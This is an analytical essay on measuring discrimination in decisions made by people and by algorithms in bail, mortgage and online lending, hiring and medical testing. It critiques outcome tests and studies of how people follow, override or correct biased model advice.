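Gary Becker, who introduced the theory of taste-based discrimination, also suggested a way to detect it, known as the outcome test. If a bank's loans to Black borrowers are more profitable than its loans to white borrowers, the bank has probably been holding Black applicants to a stricter standard. For bail, the test means checking whether released Black defendants behave better than released white defendants.

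Simple averages can mislead, however, and Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examine why in *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Suppose a judge releases anyone whose risk of misconduct is 40% or less, whatever their race. Of 100 white defendants she releases, 80 have a risk of 10% and 20 have a risk of 40%. Of 100 Black defendants she releases, 40 have a risk of 10% and 60 have a risk of 40%. Misconduct will average 16% among the white defendants and 28% among the Black defendants. She will appear to have been more lenient toward Black defendants, even though she applied the same standard to everyone.

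Arnold and colleagues found that judges in New York discriminated against Black defendants, even though released Black defendants were 6.6 percentage points more likely than released white defendants to commit misconduct. Comparing only these averages would lead to the opposite conclusion, that the judges favoured Black defendants.

The proper comparison is between white and Black defendants whom judges only just decide to release. Researchers can estimate the risk of these borderline defendants by comparing strict judges with more lenient ones. Suppose strict judges release 70 of every 100 white defendants and 14 of those released commit misconduct, while slightly more lenient judges release 80 and 19 do. The ten extra releases led to five extra cases of misconduct, so borderline white defendants have a risk of about 50%. If the same calculation gives 30% for Black defendants, judges are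 accepting a higher risk when they release white defendants. Arnold and Dobbie, with Crystal Yang, used this approach in a 2018 study and found racial bias in bail decisions.

The calculation assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict one would, plus some more. Arnold and colleagues doubt that this holds in New York, where judges with similar release rates had quite different misconduct rates among the people they released. The test also misses accurate statistical discrimination. A judge who uses race to predict risk accurately and applies the same risk cut-off to everyone will pass, even though American law forbids her to use race that way.

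Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020) raise a more basic objection in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They show that the outcome test can fail even if researchers know exactly how borderline defendants would behave. This can happen when judges have aims other than preventing misconduct, even if those aims have nothing to do with race.

Consider a judge who releases parents of young children up to a risk of 50% and everyone else up to 30%. Half the defendants of each race are parents, at every level of risk. Among white defendants, 100 have a risk of about 30% and 300 have a risk of about 50%. Among Black defendants, these numbers are the other way round. Her borderline cases are the non-parents at 30% and the parents at 50%:

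| | Non-parents at 30% | Parents at 50% | Average risk of borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50 | 150 | 45% |
| Black | 150 | 50 | 35% |

By the outcome test, this judge is harsher on Black defendants, even though changing only a defendant's race would never change her decision. Canay and colleagues show that the test can also err in the opposite direction, so that a biased judge passes or appears biased against the wrong group. The test is valid if a judge's cut-off can vary by race but not by other characteristics that the researcher can't see. This is a strong assumption, because judges are free to consider a defendant's job or family.

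Peter Hull, one of the three economists behind the New York study, defends a more limited use of the test in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*. He defines racial bias as any departure from accurate statistical discrimination. On that definition, a judge who fails the test is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome the law requires her to consider. The judge who favours parents is not ranking people that way, so she should fail. Much of the dispute is therefore about what to call her behaviour. Where the law permits only one aim, as New York's did, Hull's reading is useful for deciding whether judges are following it. Canay and colleagues have the stronger argument when the question is whether judges treat people differently because of race.

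This matters for the last part of the New York study, where Arnold and colleagues try to explain the disparity. In their model, each judge estimates risk from a noisy signal, much as Phelps's employer estimates productivity, and releases people whose estimated risk is below a cut-off that may differ by race. When they fit the model to the data, they find evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination.

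The racial bias could be dislike or false beliefs, which can't be distinguished in the model. It could also be indirect, for example if judges treat a type of charge harshly that is more common among Black defendants but doesn't predict misconduct. The statistical discrimination has two opposing parts. Black defendants' higher average risk raises judges' estimates of their risk, but the signals about them are less precise, which pulls estimates toward the group average. Because judges release most people, that average is usually below the cut-off for detention, so less precise signals lead to fewer detentions.

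Canay and colleagues' objection weakens the conclusion that part of the 4.2-point disparity is racial bias in the everyday sense. It doesn't affect the disparity itself, which can be measured without a theory of how judges decide.

### Wisconsin and Houston

New York's judges may not be typical. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge sorted defendants more accurately than a risk-scoring tool's recommendations alone would have. The trial randomly varied whether the judge saw the tool's score. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, in the 2025 work that D'Amour discusses, used methods designed for selective labels to compare the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendations. An early version of the study also found that the tool recommended cash bail unnecessarily more often for non-white defendants than for white ones, which, if correct, would make the tool more biased than the judge.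 The tool was a simple points system, much cruder than Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which may be why the two studies disagree about whether judges or algorithms predict better.

Manchanda and colleagues tested whether a short list of rules could describe how Harris County magistrates decide. They examined 22,361 cases from 2020 to 2025, in which 21 magistrates chose between a personal bond, which requires no upfront payment, and a secured bond, which does. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5% of the cases. For each magistrate, the team fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants. Trees with at most five questions in a row reproduced at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates.

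That may overstate how closely the magistrates follow rules. Before fitting those trees, the team removed about 18% of the cases because none of the best simple trees could explain them, which was bound to make the rules fit better. Manchanda and colleagues justify the removal by pointing to the 100 cases they read, all of which involved clerical errors or facts missing from the database. But if magistrates rely on private information in hard cases, removing those cases leaves out part of how they decide.

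The magistrates did not all follow the same rules. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time. When the team matched similar cases, a magistrate made the same decision in both about 76% of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. If everyone granted personal bonds at random in 17.5% of cases, any two decisions would match about 71% of the time, so the 55% is oddly low and probably partly reflects how the team sampled cases or averaged across magistrates. Still, the results strongly suggest that a defendant's chances depend heavily on which magistrate is on duty.

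Race was among the 15 most useful features for predicting the decisions of 12 of the 21 magistrates, while age was among them for all 21. This does not show that the 12 overweighted race. The ranking measures how much a feature helps predict decisions, not whether it counted for or against Black defendants, and race may be a proxy for something the magistrate saw that is not in the database. The study also has no data on what defendants did after release, so there is no benchmark for how much weight any feature deserved.

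## Lending, hiring and medical decisions

Lenders, employers and hospitals often have the records of outcomes that the Houston study lacked. A lender finds out whether a borrower repays, an employer whether an applicant passes the interview, and a hospital whether a test finds disease. But they usually learn this only about the people they chose to lend to, interview or test.

### A lender that approved everyone for a month

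One exception is an Asian online lending platform that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied in *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias*. Its loans average about $450 and last one to eight months. Its staff, working without an algorithm, approved 44% of the 311,200 applications it received between January 2015 and September 2017. They approved women more often than men, and women repaid more reliably. In a separate month, the platform approved every applicant, which showed who would have repaid.

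To find out why the staff favoured women, Hu and colleagues fitted a model of how an evaluator decides. She starts with a belief about the applicant's creditworthiness, based on features such as gender, education and income, and revises it if the applicant has borrowed before. She then weighs up

z × [p × profit if repaid − (1 − p) × loss if not] − c + chance

where p is her estimate of the probability of repayment, z is how much money matters to her, and c is a penalty that applies only to men. The penalty represents dislike, so it stays the same however many loans a man has repaid, whereas a low opinion of men in general should matter less. Returning borrowers therefore let the researchers separate the two, and both turned out to favour women.

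The next table shows how much more often women would get a loan than men, among people who would repay it. The first column comes from simulating the evaluators' decisions, and the second from a machine-learning model trained on the loans those evaluators would approve.

| Evaluators' biases | Gap in women's favour, evaluators | Gap in women's favour, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 9.7 points | 7.5 points |
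| Dislike of men removed | 6.9 points | 6.2 points |
| Lower opinion of men removed | 5.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Both removed | 2.5 points | 5.6 points |

Measured against the trained model, the evaluators added about 2 points of bias against men.

The model was less biased than the evaluators who produced its data because it was trained to predict repayment, not approval. The evaluators' dislike of men affected which loans were in the training data, but not whether those loans were repaid. The model still inherited some bias, since its gap fell to 5.6 points when it was trained on the choices of simulated unbiased evaluators. Bias reversal, which would have made the model favour men, depends on evaluators having private information, and these evaluators probably had little because they worked from an online form.

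The bottom row shows that, without their two biases, the evaluators would have had less than half the model's gap. Hu and colleagues suggest training evaluators to overcome their biases and having them assess new applicants, while a model assesses returning ones. That seems optimistic, because the unbiased evaluators exist only in a simulation.

It is also unclear how much of the evaluators' lower opinion of men was mistaken, since men did repay less reliably. Removing the effect of that opinion raised the platform's expected profit by about 4%, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign that it was harmful. But removing it can only lead to more loans for men, so profit would also rise if the evaluators had been too strict with everyone.

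### Nine million American mortgages

American mortgage lending allows a more direct comparison, because most applications also go through an automated underwriting system. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examines nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. The systems belong to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration, government-related bodies that buy or insure many home loans. The systems predict default from information such as credit history, debts and savings, and are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood. A human underwriter, who is not the loan officer dealing with the applicant, makes the final decision and can overrule the system.

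Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants, a gap of 9 points using unrounded rates. The gap would also have been about 9 points if lenders had followed the systems' recommendations, so by that comparison human discretion added nothing to the overall gap.

Underwriters could still have treated similar applicants differently, so Bhutta and colleagues also compared applicants who had more and more in common.

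| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in denials | Hispanic–white gap in denials |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9.0 points | 3.1 points |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Also similar in credit score, debts, income, loan, lender and county | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |

Lenders often departed from the systems' recommendations, so the recommendations account for only about half of the gap in lenders' decisions. This is why the second row is consistent with the finding that people and systems had the same overall gap. Many lenders set stricter standards than the systems do, and Black applicants' credit scores were over 40 points lower on average, so these standards would produce a gap even if lenders applied them identically to everyone. After adjusting for the standards, 2 of the 9 percentage points remain, which could reflect race or anything else missing from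 the data. The unexplained gap for Asian applicants was 1.4 percentage points. A well-known study by Munnell and colleagues found an unexplained gap of about 8 percentage points for Black and Hispanic applicants in the early 1990s.

Even the 2 points may overstate discrimination. The systems were 1.5 points more likely to give a negative recommendation to Black applicants than to white applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data. The systems don't receive applicants' race, so they must have been responding to features missing from that data, such as cash reserves. The difference was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation is weaker for them.

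Bhutta and colleagues ranked the 100 largest lenders by how readily they denied white applicants with the same features. The strictest lenders tended to have the largest unexplained gaps for Black applicants (a correlation of 0.63), and the least strict had almost none. The researchers infer that strict lenders have tough rules about features missing from the study's data, and that minority applicants meet those rules less often. In a smaller sample of 48 lenders, the stricter ones also made loans that were less likely to go bad.

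But discrimination could produce the same correlation. Suppose every lender denies Black applicants 25% more often than identical white ones. A lender that denies 4% of white applicants will then have a gap of 1 point, and one that denies 12% will have a gap of 3 points. The evidence from the automated systems doesn't have this weakness, so it is the better reason to think the 2 points overstate discrimination against Black applicants.

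Another clue is that the unexplained gaps were no smaller at fintech lenders, which automate more of the process. By contrast, NBER's earlier *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this line of research did not adjust for applicants' credit scores, which is a serious objection given how much those scores differ by race. Bhutta and colleagues kept their estimate of 1 to 2 points in the version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025.

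The data leave out people who never completed an application. Lenders might have discouraged some of them, though the team found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority borrowers more. Survey responses suggested that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service. Poorer service could also affect denials, since lenders often blamed unexplained denials on incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify, and applicants who get less help are more likely to have these problems.

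All these comparisons also use applicants' credit files without adjusting for earlier discrimination. Bhutta and colleagues accept that such discrimination, for example by employers, may have damaged some applicants' credit.

### Applicants whom recruiters rejected

Employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done, but one large company ran an experiment to learn about some of them. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes an algorithm that screened résumés for software engineering jobs. It was trained on four years of applications to predict whether an applicant would eventually get an offer, so anyone human screeners had rejected without an interview counted as a failure.

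During the experiment, the algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that roughly 800 of them had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company guaranteed an interview to a random half of the 800 and left the other half to the human screeners. Neither the applicants nor the interviewers knew about the experiment. The screeners interviewed about 50% of their half. The guarantee raised the interview rate by about 30 percentage points, and the extra interviews went to people the screeners would have rejected.

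These applicants passed their interviews 37% of the time. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners approved, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Those the company hired also wrote more code. Most of the algorithm's advantage came from weighting a small number of features better, since a simple formula could reproduce 70% to 90% of it. The screeners had therefore misjudged information they already had. They especially undervalued people from less prestigious colleges and people without referrals or experience.

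It is harder to say whether the screeners' errors fell on a protected group. Cowgill writes that women and racial minorities were among those who benefited, but the 2020 draft's section on differences between applicants is blank. The experiment also provides no evidence about applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners rejected.

Cowgill's theory explains why an algorithm trained on this label might not copy the screeners' biases, although it would be expected to. Suppose screeners must repeatedly choose between two applicants, one from a famous college with a 20% chance of passing the interview and one from an obscure college with a 60% chance. They prefer the famous college but are inconsistent, and 30% of the time they choose the other applicant because of their mood or some other accident. In the resulting records, 18% of applicants from the obscure college (0.3 × 60%) and 14%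 of those from the famous one (0.7 × 20%) will have received offers. An algorithm trained on these records will always choose the applicant from the obscure college, which corrects the screeners' bias.

If the screeners choose the obscure college only 20% of the time, the figures become 12% and 16%, and the algorithm will always choose the famous college. It then does worse than the screeners, who chose correctly one time in five. Although inconsistency makes people less accurate, it also produces the evidence a model needs to improve on them. But if interviewers mark down good applicants from one group severely enough, no amount of inconsistency among the screeners will correct the model.

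Cowgill also warns against judging an algorithm by its weights alone. An algorithm may penalize inexperience and still help inexperienced applicants if human screeners penalize it more.

### Two hiring models with opposite effects on race

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared recruiters with two models at a Fortune 500 company hiring for jobs in areas such as consulting and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those. The models were trained only on interviewed applicants, to predict who was hired. Applicants whom recruiters had rejected without an interview were therefore missing from the training data rather than labeled as not hired.

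The first model was a standard one that chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The second also gave a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose the model gives one applicant a 10% chance, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and another an 8% chance, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Adding a bonus of about twice the uncertainty raises their scores to about 12 and 14, so the second applicant gets the interview. The bonus is largest for people who differ most from those in the training data. Interviewing them may use up an interview on a weak applicant, but it gives the model data about others like them.

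Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select from nearly 40,000 later applicants. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (all applicants) | 13% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters | 9% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
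| Exploring model | 24% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

The recruiters favoured Black and Hispanic applicants when judged against the standard model, but disadvantaged them when judged against the exploring model. Both models apparently found better candidates than the recruiters did, so quality alone doesn't show which is the right benchmark. The standard model is closer to what people usually mean by a best predictor, because the exploring model chooses some people partly for what it can learn from them. The exploring model's 24% therefore doesn't estimate what share of the strongest applicants were Black or Hispanic. The result for women is clearer because both models chose more women than the recruiters did.

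The hiring rates for the models are estimates because many of the applicants they selected never had an interview. Li and colleagues estimated the results for these applicants from those of similar applicants who did. This works if the recruiters had no useful private information, which is plausible here because they never met the applicants at this stage and the company's software reduced each application to a standard set of fields.

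Two other comparisons rely less on that assumption. The first uses only people the company interviewed. Li and colleagues ranked them with the standard model and with a second model that imitated the recruiters, then took the top quarter of each list. The company had hired about 18% of those who were only on the standard model's list, but 7% of those who were only on the second model's list.

The second comparison comes closest to showing how rejected applicants would have done. As in the bail studies, applicants got a strict or lenient recruiter by chance, so some got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient. Among these borderline applicants, those with high scores from either model were more likely to be hired than those with low scores. Those with high scores from the exploring model were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters did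 no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that strict recruiters did not notice anything the others missed.

This study, like Cowgill's, measures quality by the company's own decisions, so the measure includes any prejudice among interviewers and managers. The exploring model might also behave differently in real use. In the study, it could learn from an applicant it chose only if the recruiters had also interviewed that person, so its estimates for unusual applicants stayed uncertain for longer. If it learned faster in real use, the bonus it gives those applicants would shrink sooner.

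*A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), a field experiment on automated interviews, followed applicants' later careers and found that an AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than recruiters did. That outcome doesn't depend on the employer's own verdict, though other employers' prejudices could still affect it. The recruiters' assessments also showed several cognitive biases that the AI's did not.

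In another field experiment, Avery and co-authors found that evaluators who had not seen AI scores rated women lower than men. They calculate that the AI tool would have to be substantially biased against women to make hiring less diverse than it would be without the tool. General-purpose language models may be less safe replacements for human evaluators. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* (2025) describes a large randomised experiment in which five leading models showed gender and racial biases.

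### Testing for heart attacks

Doctors make a similar choice when they decide whom to test for a heart attack. Chest pain, nausea or trouble breathing may be signs of one, but the quick tests are often inconclusive. Better tests include a stress test and catheterization, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart's blood vessels. Mullainathan notes in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (2021) that a heart attack is fatal in 10% to 20% of cases and that treatment roughly halves the number of deaths.

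In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) compared doctors' testing decisions with the predictions of an algorithm that uses some of the information doctors have to estimate whether a test will come back positive. Untested patients have no result to compare with the prediction, and doctors may have skipped their tests for good reasons that aren't in the records. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked patients' health afterwards. They also used differences in how many patients doctors test on different shifts, much as the bail researchers used differences between strict and lenient judges.

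Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit, and they failed to test others who needed it. Financial incentives can't easily explain both errors, since a doctor who earned more from testing would have no reason to skip the patients most likely to need it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and overweight symptoms that are salient or typical of heart attacks, such as chest pain.

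That is overweighting of an ordinary feature, which the study presents as a general error, not as bias against a group. The error would become a bias against a group if the symptom were less common in that group's heart attacks. Suppose 80% of men having a heart attack have chest pain, but only 60% of women do. A doctor who tests everyone with chest pain and nobody else will miss 20% of the men's heart attacks and 40% of the women's, without considering the patient's sex.

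### Pain that the standard reading of an X-ray misses

Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays doctors grade as equally severe. Either something other than the knee explains the difference, or doctors miss damage that causes pain when they grade the X-rays. Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested the second possibility by training a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone.

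*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a network trained on images from a long-running American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had arthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The researchers trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. Its main label was each patient's score on a pain questionnaire. The researchers also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists look for, but a model trained only on radiologists' opinions couldn't have revealed what they miss.

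The researchers measured the racial disparity as the difference in average pain between groups after adjusting for the severity of the arthritis. In an invented example with roughly the right ratio, Black patients report 10 points more pain than white patients. If the difference is still 9 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the grades explain 1 point. If it is 5 points among patients with the same score from the network, the network explains 5. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network explained five times as much of the racial disparity as earlier methods and predicted patients' pain 61% better than traditional measures.

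The standard grading therefore understated something that mattered more for Black patients, so this human error disproportionately affected a protected group. The error could have arisen without any prejudice if the grading rules left out a kind of damage more common in that group.

The finding depends on which features of the images the network used. If an X-ray contains clues to a patient's race, the network could have explained part of the gap by detecting race instead of damage. The label is also subjective, since two people whose knees are in the same condition may describe their pain differently. But such differences can't explain why a network given only the image predicts reported pain better than the grades do, unless the image also contains clues to how a patient is likely to describe pain.

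*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as an example of a newer approach, in which researchers build an algorithm to remedy a health disparity. *Assessing Pain Research* calls the result uncommon, since medical models more often risk preserving or widening such disparities. The choice of label seems to have made much of the difference, since this network learned from what patients reported, while the risk score that Obermeyer and colleagues examined learned from the cost of care.

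## What people add when a model advises them

A hospital that adopted the knee X-ray network would probably still leave the diagnosis to a doctor. Judges, recruiters and lenders also tend to see a model's advice and then decide for themselves. The gap between groups in the final decisions can differ both from the model's gap and from the gap the decision-maker would have produced alone.

### Following, overriding and correcting

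One way to describe the effect of advice is

final judgement = own estimate + influence × (model's estimate − own estimate)

where an influence of 0 means ignoring the model and 1 means copying it. Suppose a recruiter would rate a man and an equally good woman at 60 each, while a biased model rates the man at 60 and the woman at 50. If the influence is 0.5, the recruiter rates the woman at 55, so following the advice has passed on half the model's bias. Measured against the model, she has added none. The woman would still have been better off if the recruiter had never seen the advice.

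If the recruiter realises that the model underrates women, she can correct its error by giving it less influence when it rates women. With an influence of 0.1, the woman gets 59.

A model's influence can also vary in a way that hurts one group, so even a fair model can lead to unfair results. Suppose white and Black defendants are equally risky, and a model recommends releasing 80 of every 100 in each group. A judge overrides the model equally often for both groups, but detains people recommended for release in one group and releases people recommended for detention in the other, so the first group is released less often.

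| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends release | 80 | 80 |
| Judge detains them anyway | 4 | 12 |
| Model recommends detention | 20 | 20 |
| Judge releases them anyway | 12 | 4 |
| Released in the end | 88 | 72 |

The model's recommendations show no gap between the two groups, so the judge added all 16 points of the gap in her decisions. A court that monitored only how often she overrode the model would find 16 overrides per 100 cases in each group and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

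### Screeners who copied biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested how closely people follow a biased hiring tool. They had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each task showed five male candidates. Four were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three to interview, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to take two from one racial group and one from the other.

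The advice came from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. For the moderate level of bias, they copied the preferences of three real language models. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants chose two white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
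| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly favours white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favours the others | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly favours the others | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no clear racial preference without advice, but when advised they reproduced most of the tool's bias, whichever group it favored. The 90% figure sounds more extreme than it is, because even those participants also picked one non-white candidate. It works out to interviews for about 95% of white candidates and 55% of equally qualified non-white candidates, which is still a gap of 40 points. Without advice, about 75% of each group got interviews.

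Participants who called the advice poor also shifted towards it in some conditions. Participants' hiring experience, familiarity with AI and scores on a test of unconscious racial associations did not help explain their choices. Taking that test before screening seemed to make people choose up to 13% more candidates who defied racial stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

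The task made it easy to copy the model's advice. The four good candidates were nearly interchangeable, and participants got the same fee whatever they chose, so using the advice as a tie-breaker was reasonable for them. They might have resisted advice that favoured a visibly worse candidate. But real recruiters also face many near-ties, and a tool that breaks them all the same way could shut out many people.

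### Explanations that widened a gap

In an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin, described in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), online workers acted as travel agents and bid for one-night stays in New York. The analysis covers 459 workers. A bid succeeded if it was at least the host's asking price, and the participant then earned a reward based on half of what the client saved, so it paid to guess the asking price accurately. Each listing included the host's race and a photograph of someone of that race.

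Some participants bid without a model, while others saw a price prediction from one of two models, which the researchers call low-bias and high-bias. Half of those who saw a prediction also saw an explanation that used colours to show how much each feature had raised or lowered it.

Participants who bid without a model treated Black and white hosts about equally. The median participant's bids to Black hosts were lower by 0.4% of the client's budget with the low-bias model and by 8.2% with the high-bias model. These gaps partly reflect differences between the listings. For pairs of listings that were very similar apart from the host's race, the gaps were 0.8% and 3.2%.

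Explanations widened the gap, even though the high-bias model's colours showed that it marked down Black hosts. On the matched pairs, the median gap was zero without explanations and 3.6% of the budget with them. Wang and colleagues suspect that participants took the markdown for a real pattern in the market instead of a warning. The effect is modest and its p-values are around 0.03, so I would want to see it repeated.

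These participants also may not have been making a mistake. The high-bias model was an ordinary regression on actual prices with no effective fairness constraint, and Black hosts in the data charged less. Even among listings matched on size, reviews and neighbourhood, Black hosts averaged $135 a night and white hosts $162. Someone who bid less to Black hosts may therefore have been predicting more accurately. Wang and colleagues use a different standard, under which average bids to the two groups should be equal.

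People's bids were less biased than the model's predictions, which Wang and colleagues read as a sign that humans can partly correct a model. The formula for influence suggests a simpler explanation. Anyone who starts with no racial gap in their bids and moves partway towards a biased model will end up with a smaller gap than the model's, even without noticing any error. To show that people were correcting the model, the study would need to find that it influenced them less where it was wrong. Instead, when the high-bias model suggested a lower price than people would have bid alone, it influenced bids to Black hosts more than bids to white hosts.

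The effect didn't last. When participants then made ten more bids without a model, the gap between Black and white hosts was no longer significant.

### Unequal use of risk scores

People seem less willing to follow advice about crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and co-authors in which participants changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They had already made a prediction and may have been reluctant to abandon it, whereas the résumé screeners saw the advice before they chose.

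In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, also covered in the review, people with an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. The advice reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect differed by race. Green and Chen call this "disparate interactions", meaning that the same advice sways people to different degrees depending on whom it concerns.

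Something similar may happen in real courts. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia that identifies low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges often departed from its advice, and when they did, Black offenders tended to get longer sentences. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think prejudice may be the reason, but the data can't rule out some factor in the case that the tool leaves out.

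A recommendation can influence a judge beyond the information in the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to a change in the risk a judge takes when making a decision. A judge who releases someone against the recommendation may worry about being blamed if the release goes badly, and following the recommendation gives some protection from that blame.

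Albright (2023) also found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. This can happen even if no judge treats the two races differently. Suppose one judge follows 80% of lenient recommendations and hears 80 low-risk white defendants and 20 low-risk Black ones. Another judge follows 40% and hears 20 white defendants and 80 Black ones. Together they are lenient to 72 of the 100 white defendants and 48 of the 100 Black defendants.

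### What overrides did in one American city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. A points system scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The recommendations influenced judges, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched to detention. But judges still overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

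Some overrides only show that a judge is more lenient or stricter than the system. Angelova and colleagues separated this from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those miss court or get arrested again. The team would compare that 16% with the rate expected if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. Some of those people were in jail, so the team used other judges' records to estimate how they would have behaved if released, much as the New York bail studies did.

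About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The result held under several methods of estimating the missing outcomes.

A more striking claim is that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random. This looks shaky to me. The team estimates that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those whom judges did release. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so judges were jailing the safer people. That could be true, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were two points higher, the detained defendants would have been riskier than those released.

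Angelova and colleagues compared release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm would have had. By that benchmark, most judges' overrides added racial bias. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness, so there was no sign of a trade-off between the two.

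The best clue to how overrides add bias is how judges react after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues found that the judge was usually not the one who had released that person, and the arrest gave almost no information about the next defendants. But release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts. They fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among the people still released did not detectably fall, and release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift.

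An algorithm's scores don't change because of a case in the previous day's headlines, and differences between the defendants' files can't easily explain the timing. This is therefore unusually direct evidence of people adding racial bias to a model's advice.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues and used the recorded facts in much the same way. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They also reacted more to violent arrests. In a survey, the weaker judges reported giving more weight to race, but this is weak evidence because only 28 judges answered.

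### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is better suited to showing how advice affects a judge's decisions, because chance determined which cases came with advice. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that clerks calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every arrested person, but the judge got a printout of the scores only if the case number was even. The printout also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court with no payment up front.

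The first year produced 1,891 cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that seeing the recommendation had a small effect on the judge's decisions. The decisions matched it in about 70% of cases when the judge could not see it and 75% when the judge could. Even after seeing the recommendations, the judge rejected 48% of those for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond. These rates are close to the override rates in the city Angelova and colleagues studied.

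Randomisation also gets around the selective labels problem when comparing the judge's accuracy with and without advice. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without. Without advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who behave and 150 who don't. With advice, the numbers are 590 and 140. Because cases are assigned at random, both sets should contain about the same number of people who would behave, so the advice must have led to unnecessary cash bail for ten more of them. It also kept ten people who would have misbehaved from getting signature bonds, so the total number of errors is unchanged.

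The actual trial had a similar result. Advice did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. This held for white and non-white defendants and for men and women. The next table, calculated from Imai and colleagues' counts, shows who got signature bonds.

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| White | 77% | 75% |
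| Non-white | 73% | 74% |
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |

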